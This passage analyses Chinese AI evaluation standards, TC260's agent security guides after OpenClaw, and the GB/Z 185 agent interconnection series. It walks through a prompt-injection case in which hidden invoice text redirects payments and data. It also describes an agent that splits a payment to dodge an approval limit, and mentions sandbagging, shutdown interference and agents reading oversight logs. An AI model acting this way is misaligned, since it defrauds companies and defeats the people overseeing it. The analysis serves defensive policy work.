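| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 71% |

The accuracy figure overstates how well the model performs. A model that never flagged anything would still score 80%, because 160 of the 200 messages aren't complaints. Part 2 includes a note that accuracy is unreliable when the categories are very unequal in size, yet it prescribes plain accuracy for classifying texts. If the three runs produced accuracies of 87%, 84% and 87%, the final result would be their average, 86%.

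Translation has its own measure, BLEU, which compares runs of consecutive words in the model's output with a reference translation. The formula takes a weighted geometric mean of the shares of matching runs at each length and reduces the score if the output is too short. BLEU takes little computation, but a good translation that uses different words from the reference will score badly.

For open-ended work such as summaries, people mark each answer from 1 to 5, first overall and then separately for relevance, completeness, usefulness, coherence, consistency, adherence to instructions, truthfulness and harmfulness. The tester computes a weighted average for the overall mark and for each of the eight qualities, but Part 2 doesn't specify the weights.

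The standard also has no formula for combining task results into a total. Results are instead reported as a profile, which might show a model to be strong in translation and weak in mathematics. A supplier that advertises one overall score under the standard must have chosen its own way to combine the results, and a buyer should ask what it was.

### Usefulness, content safety and dangerous capability

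A usefulness test measures how well a model does the tasks its user gives it. A content safety test checks whether the model produces material that it shouldn't, such as racist abuse or instructions for fraud. A test of dangerous or autonomy-related capability measures what the model could do in the worst case, such as break into a network, copy itself to another server or keep running after an order to stop.

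In a content safety test, the tester leaves a model's safeguards on, because customers will use the model with them in place. In a test of dangerous capability, the tester tries to get past them, because a criminal would do the same and may succeed. If a model refuses to write an attack program, it passes the content safety test, but the refusal doesn't show that it can't write one.

A developer also has less reason to get the best out of its model when testing for dangerous capability than when testing for usefulness, because a high score for dangerous capability could delay the product. A standard for dangerous-capability tests would therefore need rules on how much effort the tester must make.

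Part 2 overwhelmingly tests usefulness. Its content safety component is the harmfulness score, which covers bias, violence, discrimination, breaches of law or basic ethics, and content that conflicts with China's "core socialist values". To earn a 5, the model must firmly refuse every potentially harmful question and give no indirect help.

This component has two weaknesses. First, none of the 46 tasks consists of harmful requests, so a person who marks 200 summaries of business reports may never see the model refuse anything and can hardly judge how well it does so. Second, averages hide rare failures. If 190 answers earn a 5 for harmlessness and ten earn a 1, the equally weighted average is 4.8 out of 5, although the model may have directly helped with ten harmful requests. Averaging is a reasonable way to mark style, but if the harmful answers are instructions for making a weapon, the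 ten failures matter more than the average.

SESEC reports that CESI presents the series as China's first national evaluation framework for large models and says it will ensure that their performance, safety and services comply with the law. The safety claim seems overstated given what Part 2 contains.

TC260's own standard, GB/T 45654-2025, covers content much more. It sets security requirements for generative AI services. SAMR and the standards administration issued it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. Its main chapters cover training data, the model and the provider's security measures. One annex lists the main risks in training data and generated content. Another, which takes up more than half of the document's 22 numbered pages, describes ways to assess safety.

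Some of the 2025 standard's priorities come from its 2024 forerunner, which named more than 30 risks and was translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET notes that some of these risks, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal information, are familiar in other countries, while guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history are specific to its censored internet. CSET also translated the 2025 standard, as SAMR's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). In the introduction, CSET questions how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

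| Standard | Usefulness | Content safety | Dangerous or autonomy-related capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB/T 45288, Part 1 | General requirements for large-model systems | No section | No section |
| GB/T 45288, Part 2 | 46 tasks | One mark for harmfulness | None |
| GB/T 45288, Part 3 | Rating of the supplier's services | No section | No section |
| GB/T 45654 | No section | Main subject | No section |

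The tests overlap somewhat. If a model suddenly improved at finding faults in code, a careful developer could take that as a reason to test its ability to attack real software. Part 2 doesn't require anyone to draw that conclusion. It also lets the tester decide how difficult the questions are, and the tester may choose programs too simple to reveal such an improvement.

### SC42's newer projects

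The SC42 subcommittee listed evaluation benchmarks for large models and for computing power among its priorities in July 2025, and kept both in December. It plans to keep extending this benchmark system in 2026. Besides Parts 4 to 7, SESEC lists guidance projects on testing large video models and on measuring how well a system understands sound. These projects extend usefulness testing to more kinds of data.

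Another SC42 standard, GB/T 46347-2025, is closer to safety. Published in October 2025, it covers how to assess a company's ability to manage AI risks, and includes risk levels, requirements for the company's capabilities and a way to calculate a rating. It could help a company find gaps in its own procedures. But it assesses how the company manages risk, and a well-organised company can still have a model whose dangerous abilities nobody has measured.

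Industry associations are also writing evaluation standards. The China Electronics Standardization Association's *13 项团体标准编号、名称、主要内容等一览表* (2025) lists T/CESA 1436.1-2025, which covers language models. The standard sets out abilities, tasks, metrics and methods for organisations that test models professionally.

Agents are the obvious gap in the evaluation standards. SESEC's December 2025 list of SC42's agent projects has nine entries, and none of their titles refers to evaluation. Seven are about how agents connect, one is about agent platforms and one is about agents that handle several kinds of data. These projects offer little help to a developer who wants to know whether an agent completes its tasks reliably, and TC260's guides are about agent security.

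### Why start with usefulness?

The best argument for standardising tests of usefulness first is that buyers need them. The introduction to GB/T 45288 describes a market with more than a hundred models and leaderboards, where users struggle to judge what a product can do. A hospital or bank can't easily check a supplier's claims if each supplier chooses its own test.

Other bodies already use the series. *大语言模型金融领域应用评测指南* (2025), an association guide for financial institutions in the Chengdu and Chongqing area, cites Part 2 and aims to help them compare and choose models. *政务大模型通用技术与应用支撑能力要求* (2025), an association standard on large models for government, cites Parts 1 and 3. It is for suppliers checking their own services, agencies setting requirements for suppliers, and outside assessors. A supplier that ignores the series may therefore lose contracts.

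Zhong and Li make a similar case for comparability in *A Standardized Framework for Evaluating Language Quality of Chinese Large Language Models*, which describes current evaluation of these models as "fragmented and benchmark-centric". GB/T 45288 only partly reduces this fragmentation, because it standardises the method but lets each tester choose the questions. Two laboratories could both follow Part 2, use different questions and rank the same two models in opposite orders. A buyer who wants a fair comparison still needs one laboratory to test both models.

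Usefulness tests are also easier to standardise. Classification and translation can be scored with well-known formulas, whereas methods for detecting a model that hides its abilities are still immature. MIIT's 2024 guidelines set a target of at least 50 new national and sector standards by 2026, which probably favours subjects that committees can finish quickly. These reasons make SC42's starting point understandable, but they don't show that tests of dangerous capability can wait, since models will keep improving whichever standard comes first.

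### How quickly the tests go out of date

The main objection to any fixed test is that models learn the answers. *认知对齐·场景深耕·生态协同*, a paper in the World Internet Conference's think-tank series, argues that some of the world's leading general benchmarks have already entered the training data of major models. It says the resulting scores are seriously distorted, with models topping the leaderboards but disappointing in practice.

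SC42's drafters partly anticipated this. Part 2 doesn't contain a fixed set of questions that a developer could train on, and it requires testers to write some of their own questions and update them. However, it sets no timetable for updates, and it doesn't require testers to keep the questions secret or check whether a model was trained on them. A laboratory could reuse an old test for years with a few additions and still claim to follow the standard.

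Frequent updates also make scores harder to compare across years. If a laboratory replaces half its questions each year, a model's improvement from 80% to 85% may only mean that the new questions are easier. The usual remedy is to run a fixed, secret set of questions alongside the new ones each year, but Part 2 has no provision for this.

The list of tasks will also become outdated, even if the questions are updated. Part 2 is designed for models that answer prompts, so it has no task in which a model works for several hours with real software. The mathematics section lists arithmetic, algebra, geometry, everyday problems and statistics. Testers may add harder material, but a test that kept to the list would probably do little to distinguish the best models of 2026. SC42 can add parts to the series, as it is doing for code and speech, but each must be drafted and approved separately.

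### Which of the seven requirements the series contains

GB/T 45288 partly covers one requirement, capability tests. Part 2 gives testers a usable routine for measuring abilities, with minimum numbers of questions, repeated runs and rules for markers. A future standard on dangerous capabilities could use much of this routine. But GB/T 45288 doesn't specify which dangerous abilities to test or how to detect a model that deliberately does badly. Averaging three runs reduces the effect of chance, but it wouldn't expose a model that deliberately did badly in all three.

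Part 2 of the series requires a model to pass the basic tasks before further testing, but doesn't make development or release depend on passing. The human checks on a judging model cover the marks it gives, not the actions of the model under test. Part 3 covers running a service, which normally involves some monitoring for faults, but its outline has no section on a model that evades its operators. The outlines of Parts 1 and 3 and the text of Part 2 also have no section on limiting a model's permissions, stopping it or responding to an incident.

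## What do the agent security guides require?

SC42's evaluation standards don't test agents, but TC260 has had a security guide for agents since 1 July 2026. Together with several drafts and industry guides, it covers everything from the first risk assessment to the deletion of the agent's data. Most of the controls come from ordinary computer security. The user gives the agent few permissions, runs it in isolation, has a person approve risky operations and keeps logs. These measures should stop many outside attacks, but they are less effective against an agent that departs from its task when nobody is attacking it, which is closer to loss of control.

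### From OpenClaw to a general guide

OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model run system commands, open files and operate the browser on a computer, prompted much of this work. Leading Chinese AI and cloud companies offered one-click installation, and organizations in finance, manufacturing and government began trials, according to AIIA (2026), an alliance of Chinese AI companies and institutes. Shanghai Jian Qiao University's *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, a warning to users, put the number of copies exposed to the public internet at more than 340,000 worldwide. By default, older versions accepted connections from any network address instead of only from the same computer.

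The national emergency response centre (CNCERT-CC) and the Cyber Security Association of China issued official advice on 22 March 2026. According to Newsgd's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers, developers*, they recommended that ordinary users install OpenClaw on a dedicated device or a virtual machine (a simulated computer sealed off from the real one).

TC260 opened its own consultation nine days later. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on cybersecurity standard practice* (2026) says it ran from 31 March to 15 April. MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* reports that the draft came out on a Tuesday, which is consistent with the 31 March date. The draft covered only open-source agents such as OpenClaw.

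The July guide is almost certainly the final version of that draft. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines for deployment* (2026) puts the March consultation and the July release on one timeline, as stages of the same measure. The titles also match, except that the July title drops "OpenClaw-type" and refers to agents in general. TC260 therefore widened the guide's scope in three months. The change makes sense because any agent with the same access would pose similar risks, but a general guide can give less detail about particular settings, such as OpenClaw's open network port.

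USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* says the July guide is meant to help individuals and organisations that assess, deploy, operate or retire agents. The guide is based on China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) summarises the guide's main provisions as a security assessment before use, hardening before deployment, strict permission controls throughout, and secure erasure of data at the end. A practice guide has no legal force, although MLex writes that this one "requires" these measures.

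In January 2026 the TC260 secretariat released a more detailed but also more general text for comment, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则*. It is the general part of a planned series on the safe use of AI in every industry. Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Xiaomi and two of China's largest banks helped to draft it. It applies to agents as to any other AI application, but the word "agent" appears only in the glossary.

Appendix 2 of Framework 3.0 deals specifically with agents. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) describes a data processing standard for agents proposed by WG8, TC260's data security group. MIIT/TC1 has launched a project on general security requirements for agents, according to *AI Standards for Global Impact* from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The earliest of these is an association standard, the China Software Industry Association's *Security requirements for action of artificial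 intelligence agent* (2025), which took effect on 10 October 2025.

### Assessment before use

Under the January draft, a company starts by deciding whether it needs the AI application. It then identifies the risks, using Framework 2.0 as a reference, and gives the application one of five risk grades. It also rates the security maturity of every organisation that will build, install or run the application. Each organisation's maturity level must be at least as high as the application's risk grade.

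If a company gives a payment agent the third grade but the contractor that will run it reaches only the second maturity level, the company must either help the contractor improve or replace it. The rule is sensible because it stops a company from buying a risky system and handing it to people who can't manage it. However, it depends on WG9's standard for rating maturity, which is unfinished.

The company must also name one person with primary responsibility for safety. It must record key decisions, such as which model it chose and where the model runs, so that investigators can trace responsibility after a serious incident.

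For the testing stage, which follows development, the January draft contains specific tests for systems that generate content, control physical devices or take part in major decisions. An office agent doesn't fit any of these categories well. It produces text, but the danger lies in what it sends, deletes or pays for. A tester could follow the draft closely and confirm that the agent refuses to write illegal content without checking whether it pays the right supplier.

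If a system falls slightly short of its planned security level, the developer adjusts the model and tests again until it passes. If the gap is large, the developer must go back to the design stage. This makes deployment conditional on reaching the planned level, a condition the large-model evaluation standards lack. The condition is weakened because the organisation sets that level itself.

More suitable tests for agents are in preparation. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, has built what ITU calls a "Trusted Agent Testbed". It supports protocol verification and benchmark, collaboration and security tests. According to ITU, it aims to advance standards, reduce the cost of testing and improve coordination. In its description, ITU doesn't say whether the security tests check that an agent stays on its task, though they would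 be the natural place to do so.

*Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed scheme, with 55 metrics under four headings. It combines static tests, dynamic tests and exercises in which testers attack the agent. Han, Chen and colleagues, who work at China Mobile, submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical protocols for the internet. Attack exercises can show whether an outsider can push an agent off its task. Testers would need to give the agent long, ordinary jobs with tempting shortcuts to find out whether it would leave its task unprompted.

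An industry guide of June 2026 shows how easily an agent's security against attackers can be confused with its user's ability to correct it. *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (曹 and 向, 2026) reports that Xinhua's website and CAICT published the guide, which sets five levels of security for assistant agents. The top level is called "autonomous" (自治级), but its definition is about layered defences, audit trails and resistance to advanced, persistent attackers. An agent could presumably earn the top rating because hackers can't break into it, even if its own user can't easily correct it.

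### Permissions, credentials and isolation

An agent's permissions determine which accounts, data and tools it can use. The usual rule is least privilege, which means the agent gets only the access its task needs. An agent that checks invoices, for example, needs to read the accounts mailbox but not the chief executive's mail. OhmyNews reports that Appendix 2 of Framework 3.0 contains this rule, and MLex's summary of the July guide mentions strict permission control throughout an agent's life.

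Access lists alone don't solve the problem. The law firm Han Kun, in *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（四）*, points out that a successful call to a software interface shows only that the system could make the call, not that anyone authorised it. In its example, an owner who orders a robot to complete a purchase has not authorised it to choose any supplier, accept any price and pay. An office agent has the same problem whenever its accounts let it do more than it was authorised to do for the current task.

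WG8's proposal comes closest to an answer. SESEC reports that it includes checks whenever a running agent retrieves information, calls a tool or writes to its long-term memory. Each check tests whether the agent is authorised to take the action and whether the action uses only the data it needs. Whitelists limit what the agent can reach. A tool receives only the information it needs rather than the whole session history, so a currency converter would get an amount and two currencies but not the customer's emails.

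The proposal also covers data that the agent derives from other data. If an agent summarises a confidential contract, the summary and any entry the agent saves in its memory get the same protection as the contract. Agents constantly summarise what they read and may use a summary weeks later in another task, so without this rule confidential information could lose its protection.

*从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a legal analysis on the website Mondaq, describes an administrator's agent that keeps a login key in its memory. An ordinary user gets the agent to use the key to create an unauthorised account. According to OhmyNews, Appendix 2 requires each agent to have a unique identity, and its credentials (passwords and digital keys) to be withdrawn when it is retired. If an agent logs in under its own identity, a company can cut off its access without locking out an employee, and can tell from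 the logs which of them acted.

Isolation limits the damage if the other controls fail. The January draft recommends isolated software containers for systems in a public cloud, and firewalls, intrusion detection and strict access control for those on a company's own servers. The June guide for assistant agents adds a sandbox for running operations and a gateway that every tool call must pass through. The gateway matters because most useful agents can't be completely isolated. An office agent, for example, needs access to email and payments to do its job.

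### Approval, logs and abnormal behaviour

According to OhmyNews, Appendix 2 requires a person to approve high-risk operations. WG8's proposal is stricter for cases involving critical infrastructure, state authorities or automated high-risk operations, and requires two people to verify the action "where necessary". SESEC's summary doesn't specify who decides when dual verification is necessary or whether the two people must check independently. If the second person simply trusts the first, the second check adds little protection.

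Approval also takes time. If an agent prepares 200 payments a day and a clerk spends three minutes on each, checking takes ten hours. The clerk will probably start approving payments without reading them. ITU warns of a "crisis of review", in which AI produces output so quickly and easily that the responsible person either delays the work or gives "rubber-stamp approval".

ITU's publication suggests moving the review earlier. People would describe in advance, in an auditable form, the system in which the agent works and what counts as safe behaviour there. The agent would then have to supply evidence that each action complies. For payments, the company might allow transfers only to accounts on its supplier register and require a matching order and delivery note. A clerk would then need to check only the exceptions. A separate program has to check the evidence, since an agent that has misread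 an invoice could supply misleading evidence.

The guidance on logs and monitoring is less specific. The January draft mentions operation audits and logs for systems in a public cloud. Once a system is in operation, the draft calls for regular testing and continuous monitoring for malicious inputs. An annex adds that the operation stage includes watching the system's condition and promptly reporting abnormal behaviour, but it doesn't explain what counts as abnormal for an agent. Monitoring inputs suits a chatbot, but the warning sign with an agent is often an action, such as a first payment to an unknown account, which WG8's checks on tool calls would be more likely to catch.

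The draft also provides for repeat testing every year and after a small change in risk. If the system's intelligence, use or scale changes significantly, the company has to test whether its safety design still works and return to the planning stage if it doesn't. This could matter a lot for agents, because a supplier can quickly replace the underlying model without renaming the product. But the draft doesn't define a significant change, so a company could treat a switch to a much more capable model as a routine update.

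### Stopping and retiring an agent

The January draft asks companies to plan for one-click takeover by a person, a return to an earlier version, and emergency shutdown. It connects these measures with the principle that people keep final control. The section on operation puts both 应 ("shall") and 宜 ("should") before the passage on having an emergency shutdown or a backup service. This is probably a slip, but it leaves unclear whether the rule is binding, because in Chinese standards 应 marks a requirement and 宜 a recommendation.

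The draft requires operators of AI that interacts with people in physical space to provide a way to switch the system off by hand, so that it can still be stopped if it goes out of control. The draft has no similar provision for software that acts only on other software. Such an agent could copy a task to another machine or schedule it for the next morning, and closing the program on the screen wouldn't stop the task.

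The draft does not cover agents that interfere with their own shutdown. Eight months later, TC260 cited reports of models that had done so. A company can keep the stop control out of the agent's reach and also cancel the agent's credentials when it shuts the agent down.

Retirement is one of the better-developed stages. Under the January draft, the company assesses the effects of switching a system off, informs users and the authorities, and helps users move to a replacement. It then destroys model files, training data, user data and settings so that nobody can recover them. OhmyNews reports that Appendix 2 also covers withdrawing credentials and removing leftover processes. The outlet compares the whole arrangement to a personnel system that hires employees, delegates authority to them and handles their departure.

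If an agent has sent customer data to a stranger, a company that immediately deletes the agent's memory and logs may never find the cause, because they are the best evidence of what happened. As an exception to deletion, the January draft allows a company to archive the minimum it needs, in isolation and for a stated period. After an incident, the company should archive that evidence before deleting anything.

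### An invoice with hidden instructions

Suppose a company's office agent reads the accounts mailbox, matches invoices with orders and prepares payments. It receives a PDF invoice for 48,000 yuan that appears to come from a regular supplier. White text on the white background says that the supplier has a new bank account and that the payment is urgent, and instructs the agent to forward last year's invoices to an outside address. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them.

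The table shows which control should act at each step. The final column is this reference's analysis.

| Step | Control that should act | Source of the control | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice arrives | A filter blocks hidden instructions | January draft | The agent reads them along with the invoice |
| The agent looks up last year's invoices | A check compares the retrieval with its task | SESEC | The agent now holds data that it didn't need |
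| It saves the new bank account | A check on writing to memory | SESEC | Later, genuine invoices also go to the wrong account |
| It tries to forward the old invoices | A whitelist blocks the unknown recipient | SESEC | The data leaves, and a shutdown can't bring it back |
| It tries to pay | Least privilege lets it prepare a payment but not release one | OhmyNews | The money can leave without anyone seeing the request |
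| The payment waits for approval | One or two people check it | OhmyNews, SESEC | A hurried manager approves it |
| The activity looks unusual | Monitoring raises an alarm | January draft | The company finds out when the real supplier complains |
| The company reacts | Emergency shutdown and return to an earlier version | January draft | Scheduled payments continue |
| The company retires the agent | It withdraws credentials and clears leftover processes | OhmyNews | Someone can still use the old access |

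The filter is the cheapest control but can't be the only one, because an attacker can try many times and needs only one success. Suppose the filter catches 95% of malicious invoices and the attacker sends 50 differently worded versions. If each has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and a company might block the sender after the first few.

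The limit on releasing payments is much stronger because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack. An agent without the right to release money can't release it, however cleverly the attacker words the invoice. This is less convenient for the company, since a person has to complete every payment, but it could let the agent pay small, regular bills to known accounts.

Human approval may then fail as a safeguard even though the logs show a proper approval by an authorised person. The Mondaq analysis describes a finance assistant that recommends an urgent payment based on a forged invoice, and a manager who trusts its explanation and approves. In the example here, the manager should see the old and new bank details side by side and call the supplier on a number already on file. A summary written by the agent isn't enough, because the attacker has already influenced the agent.

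The June guide for assistant agents requires human review of operations involving money in financial services. An ordinary company's office agent would come under the guide's more general rule on reviewing high-risk operations. Such a company could reasonably treat any change in a supplier's bank details as high-risk, even if the payment is small.

Memory needs particular care during the clean-up. If the company restores an earlier version of the software but keeps the agent's memory, the false bank account may still be there. The agent would then pay the attacker again when next month's invoice arrives, and filters would have nothing to block because the invoice is genuine.

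### The same agent without an attacker

Now suppose the invoice is genuine. The company has told the agent to clear all unpaid bills by Friday, but any payment above 10,000 yuan needs approval from a manager who is on holiday. The agent splits the 48,000 yuan invoice into five payments of 9,600 yuan. The supplier receives the correct amount, but the agent has bypassed the company's approval requirement.

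Most of the defences in the table would miss this. The invoice contains nothing for a filter to find, the supplier is on the whitelist, and each payment is within the agent's limit. A check on the total for each invoice would catch the trick, as would monitoring that covers a series of actions instead of one at a time. WG8's checks might also work if they compare each payment with the purpose of the limit. But SESEC describes them as checks on authorisation and the use of data, which each of the five payments could pass.

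ITU gives a household example, in which a smart-home agent switches off the refrigerator to save energy and ignores the food inside. The agent pursues its goal without taking into account what else its owner cares about. This can happen even if nobody has attacked the agent and it has no goal of escaping control. The harm grows with the agent's access, so an error that would only make a chatbot's answer worse can be serious when an agent controls money or machines.

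Chinese officials and experts recognise the difference. Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of MIIT, told a security conference that the risk had widened from "technical faults" to "decisions out of control" (赖 and 黄, 2026, *筑牢智能体发展安全防线*). He called this an inherent risk and said a deviation or disturbance could lead an agent to act against human expectations, with unpredictable results. The university's OpenClaw notice also lists prompt injection separately from the agent's own misunderstandings, which could make it delete emails or send out passwords.

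The distinction between disobedient and misused agents is easier to miss when writers turn to remedies. Zhao Jingwu (2026), in *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务*, a commentary in the newspaper Legal Daily, first discusses attacks by agents that are out of control. He argues that such attacks favour the attacker, because an agent can search for weaknesses and guess passwords without tiring, while the defenders still depend on people. He then discusses criminals who use agents to impersonate others and approach large numbers of victims. In that case, the agent is doing what its user wants. A company can defend itself against both with better network security, but the owner of a disobedient agent also needs a way to correct it.

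The January draft focuses heavily on defending against attackers, with specific measures against prompt injection, poisoned data, back doors, software vulnerabilities and malicious inputs. For control of the system itself, it includes the principle of final human control, the three emergency measures and the manual switch for physical systems. Much less of the text covers how to recognise that a system has strayed from its task, and an operator who can't recognise this may not know when to use the switch.

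Appendix 2 of Framework 3.0 seems better balanced, because least privilege and human approval work against both a hijacked agent and one that misbehaves on its own. However, OhmyNews's account includes nothing on checking whether an agent still follows its original instructions. The written commitments in the industry pledge of November 2026 go a little further. Zaobao reports that the signatories promised to guard against agents that get out of control because of technical defects or outside attacks, and to protect the user's final control over important matters.

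There is a good case for starting with security, because many security tools work regardless of why an agent misbehaves, and companies already know how to use them. An agent that can't access the payroll can't damage it, whether a criminal has hijacked the agent or it has misunderstood a request. The exposed copies of OpenClaw also give Chinese firms evidence of the outside threat, while probably few of them have seen an agent deliberately get around its limits.

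Unlike an outside attacker, the agent already has valid credentials and information about the company's procedures, and it may be able to read the logs that people use to check on it. A company that trusts its agent and defends only against outsiders will be poorly prepared if the agent departs from its task. The guides would cover this case better if they told companies to protect logs, approval rules and shutdown controls from the agent as well as from hackers.

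### How the guides meet the seven requirements

The texts touch on all seven requirements, some only slightly. The table combines the January draft, the July guide, WG8's proposal, Appendix 2 and the work of MIIT and CAICT. No company has to follow any of them, and WG8's text in particular may change before it becomes a standard.

| Requirement | What the texts offer | What is missing or unclear |
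|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Security assessment before use, CAICT's testbed | Tests for an agent that leaves its task or hides its abilities |
| Permission limits | Least privilege, whitelists, checks during operation | Limits that follow the purpose of a task |
| Human approval | Approval of high-risk operations, sometimes by two people | Which operations count, and what the approver must see |
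| Monitoring | Monitoring of inputs, checks on retrieval, tools and memory | Warning signs spread over many small actions |
| A means of stopping | Takeover, return to an earlier version, emergency shutdown | Protection of these controls from the agent |
| Incident response | Emergency plans, a named person in charge | Plans for harm that an agent causes in other organisations' systems |
| Thresholds | New tests or a new design after a failed test | A minimum standard that the company doesn't set for itself |

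Permission limits are the strongest part of the guides, and a company could adopt most of them now. Capability tests could improve fairly quickly if CAICT or China Mobile added long tasks that the agent can't finish without breaking a rule, so that it must either break the rule or admit that it can't finish. Testers could then count how often it breaks the rule. The split payment would make a good test case, since any company with an approval limit could reproduce it with fake money.

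For incident response, the January draft refers companies to a 2025 practice guide on emergencies in generative AI services. A company can often withdraw or correct a harmful answer from such a service, but a company whose agent has changed records at a bank and a supplier can't repair the damage alone and has to warn both quickly.

Thresholds remain the hardest requirement to meet, because a company in a hurry could plan for a lower level of security and still pass the January draft's tests. An outside assessor would make that harder. Zhao Jingwu notes that the national informatisation plan for the next five years calls for better assessment and official filing of agents. This could eventually let regulators refuse a weak assessment, but only if they had a published minimum to compare it with.

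## How are agents to be identified and connected?

A company's own permission limits and logs aren't enough once its agent deals with other companies' agents. Suppose a property manager's AI assistant hires a repair firm through the firm's agent. The assistant has to find the firm, and the firm has to know that the request really comes from the manager. If something goes wrong, everyone needs a record of who authorised what. China has published a seven-part guidance document on connecting agents, GB/Z 185-2026, and TC260 has drafted a guide to securing their exchanges. Official and press accounts of these texts contain much more about identifying an agent than about controlling what it does next.

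### What GB/Z 185-2026 contains

SAMR, the market regulator, presented the series at a press conference on 26 June 2026. Zhu Meina, a deputy head of its standards department, described three problems, according to 宜. Agents from different suppliers can't easily work together, and companies waste money building the same connections repeatedly. The third problem, the only one mainly about security, is that the lack of a common identity system makes impersonation and data leaks more likely.

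Chinese news reports call the seven parts national standards, but as GB/Z documents they are only guidance. Zhu defended this as an "agile" arrangement that allows several technical approaches and leaves room for trial and error. PlusStd's online catalogue entry, *GB/Z 185.2-2026* (2026), dates Part 2 to 22 May, so the text was probably ready well before the press conference. 马 (2026) counts eight documents in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, almost certainly by mistake, because the article names only seven subjects.

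The table combines the titles in SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) with the contents described in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026).

| Part | Title | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General architecture | The services that a network of agents needs |
| 2 | Identity code | The format, allocation and management of codes |
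| 3 | Identity management | Registration, accounts, credentials and authentication |
| 4 | Agent description | How to register, publish and update an account of what an agent can do |
| 5 | Agent discovery | How one agent finds another |
| 6 | Agent interaction | Exchanges between two agents, within a group, or a mixture |
| 7 | Agent tool invocation | Procedures and data formats for calling outside tools |

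CESI led the drafting under MIIT's guidance, with more than 70 organisations taking part. They received over 600 comments and built a prototype to check the main functions, according to 宜. SESEC reports that the series introduces a Chinese protocol set called Agent Interconnection Protocols.

American companies have already introduced alternatives. Anthropic's MCP connects models to tools, and Google's A2A connects agents to one another. MIIT acknowledges both but argues that neither has won general agreement or fully meets the industry's needs, without specifying which needs are unmet. A supplier that sells agents in China and abroad may therefore have to support two sets of protocols, although the stated aim is to make connection cheaper.

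### From registration to a finished task

An agent's identity consists of a code, an account and credentials. An identity registration service provider verifies the agent, opens the account, assigns the code and issues the credentials. MIIT says each code belongs to a single agent and has a hierarchical structure. Presumably it works like a phone number, whose first digits identify a country or region.

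An impostor can copy the code, so the credentials have to show that the agent is entitled to use it. One common method uses a pair of matching digital keys, one secret and one public. The repair firm's agent sends the assistant a random number, the assistant signs it with its secret key, and the repair agent checks the signature with the public key. An impostor who knows only the code can't produce the signature. Under GB/Z 185, the two agents must authenticate each other before any interaction, so the assistant would also check the repair agent.

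Before that, the assistant has to find the repair agent. The firm publishes a description of what its agent can do. An interconnection service stores these descriptions, helps agents find one another and routes their messages. Once the agents authenticate each other, their credentials determine what each can access. They then do the work, calling outside tools if needed, and the user receives the result.

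MIIT expects users to be able to see each agent's identity, abilities and level of trust. The trust level needs some caution, because a registration provider can confirm that an agent belongs to a real repair firm without knowing whether the agent handles repairs well. SC42's December 2025 list of agent projects had no titles about evaluation, so a buyer may have little to go on except the supplier's own description.

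The rules for recording what agents do are also less developed than the identity system. 赵 reported that officials promised a mechanism to trace the whole process, and a unique code should help with that. But MIIT's explanation doesn't specify which actions an agent must log, who keeps the log or for how long. Zhu announced that a separate standard on auditing agents would follow. Until it does, an investigator could probably identify the agents involved but would depend on each company's own logs to reconstruct what they did.

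More than 50 companies were running pilots of the system by late June. Officials issued the first codes, over 2,000 of them (宜, citing the state broadcaster), to agents in key industries at a ceremony in Beijing on 21 July. This shows that registration works on a small scale. The system will face a harder test when a provider has to revoke the code of an agent that many other companies use.

SAMR intends to make the identity code standards mandatory. SESEC reports that this will follow pilots and enough feedback from real use, and warns that every agent operating in China may soon need a code. A mandatory code makes sense, because a fraudster has little reason to register voluntarily. But it would achieve little unless other agents and services refused to deal with unregistered agents. It would also reduce privacy, since anyone who could link the codes to detailed logs would learn a lot about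 the people the agents work for.

### TC260's guide to secure interaction

TC260 consulted on a draft practice guide on agent interaction security from 29 July to 12 August 2026. The Digital Policy Alert (2026) timeline lists no final version after the consultation closed. If TC260 works as fast as it did on the OpenClaw draft, it should publish the final guide around the end of October.

The draft recommends safeguards that companies providing agent services can apply to exchanges between agents and between agents and outside tools. According to MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026), its subjects include identity authentication, access control and secure communication. The draft will not be binding, but MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* connects it with the project, approved in July, to write a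 mandatory standard for agents. Companies therefore have some reason to treat the draft as an early indication of what may become compulsory.

Secure communication normally includes message integrity, which lets the recipient detect any change made to a message on the way. The sender attaches a digital signature computed from the message, so if someone changes "one room" to "one floor" during transmission, the signature no longer matches. This works well against an outsider on the network, but it doesn't help when an agent in the middle of a chain misunderstands a message and writes a new one, because the agent's signature on the new message will be valid.

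Delegation is therefore the harder problem. When one agent hands a task to another, the second agent needs authority to carry it out, and it may pass part of that authority to a third. A sensible rule is that each agent can pass on no more authority than it received. If P₁ is the set of actions the user allowed, and P₂ and P₃ are the sets available to the next two agents for this task, then P₃ ⊆ P₂ ⊆ P₁.

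Access control can enforce this rule, but a basic version checks only the permissions of the agent making the request, not what the user who started the chain wanted. The final text of TC260's guide could therefore cover authentication, access control and secure communication thoroughly without solving the delegation problem. It should be judged on whether it limits the authority an agent can pass on.

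### One request through three agents

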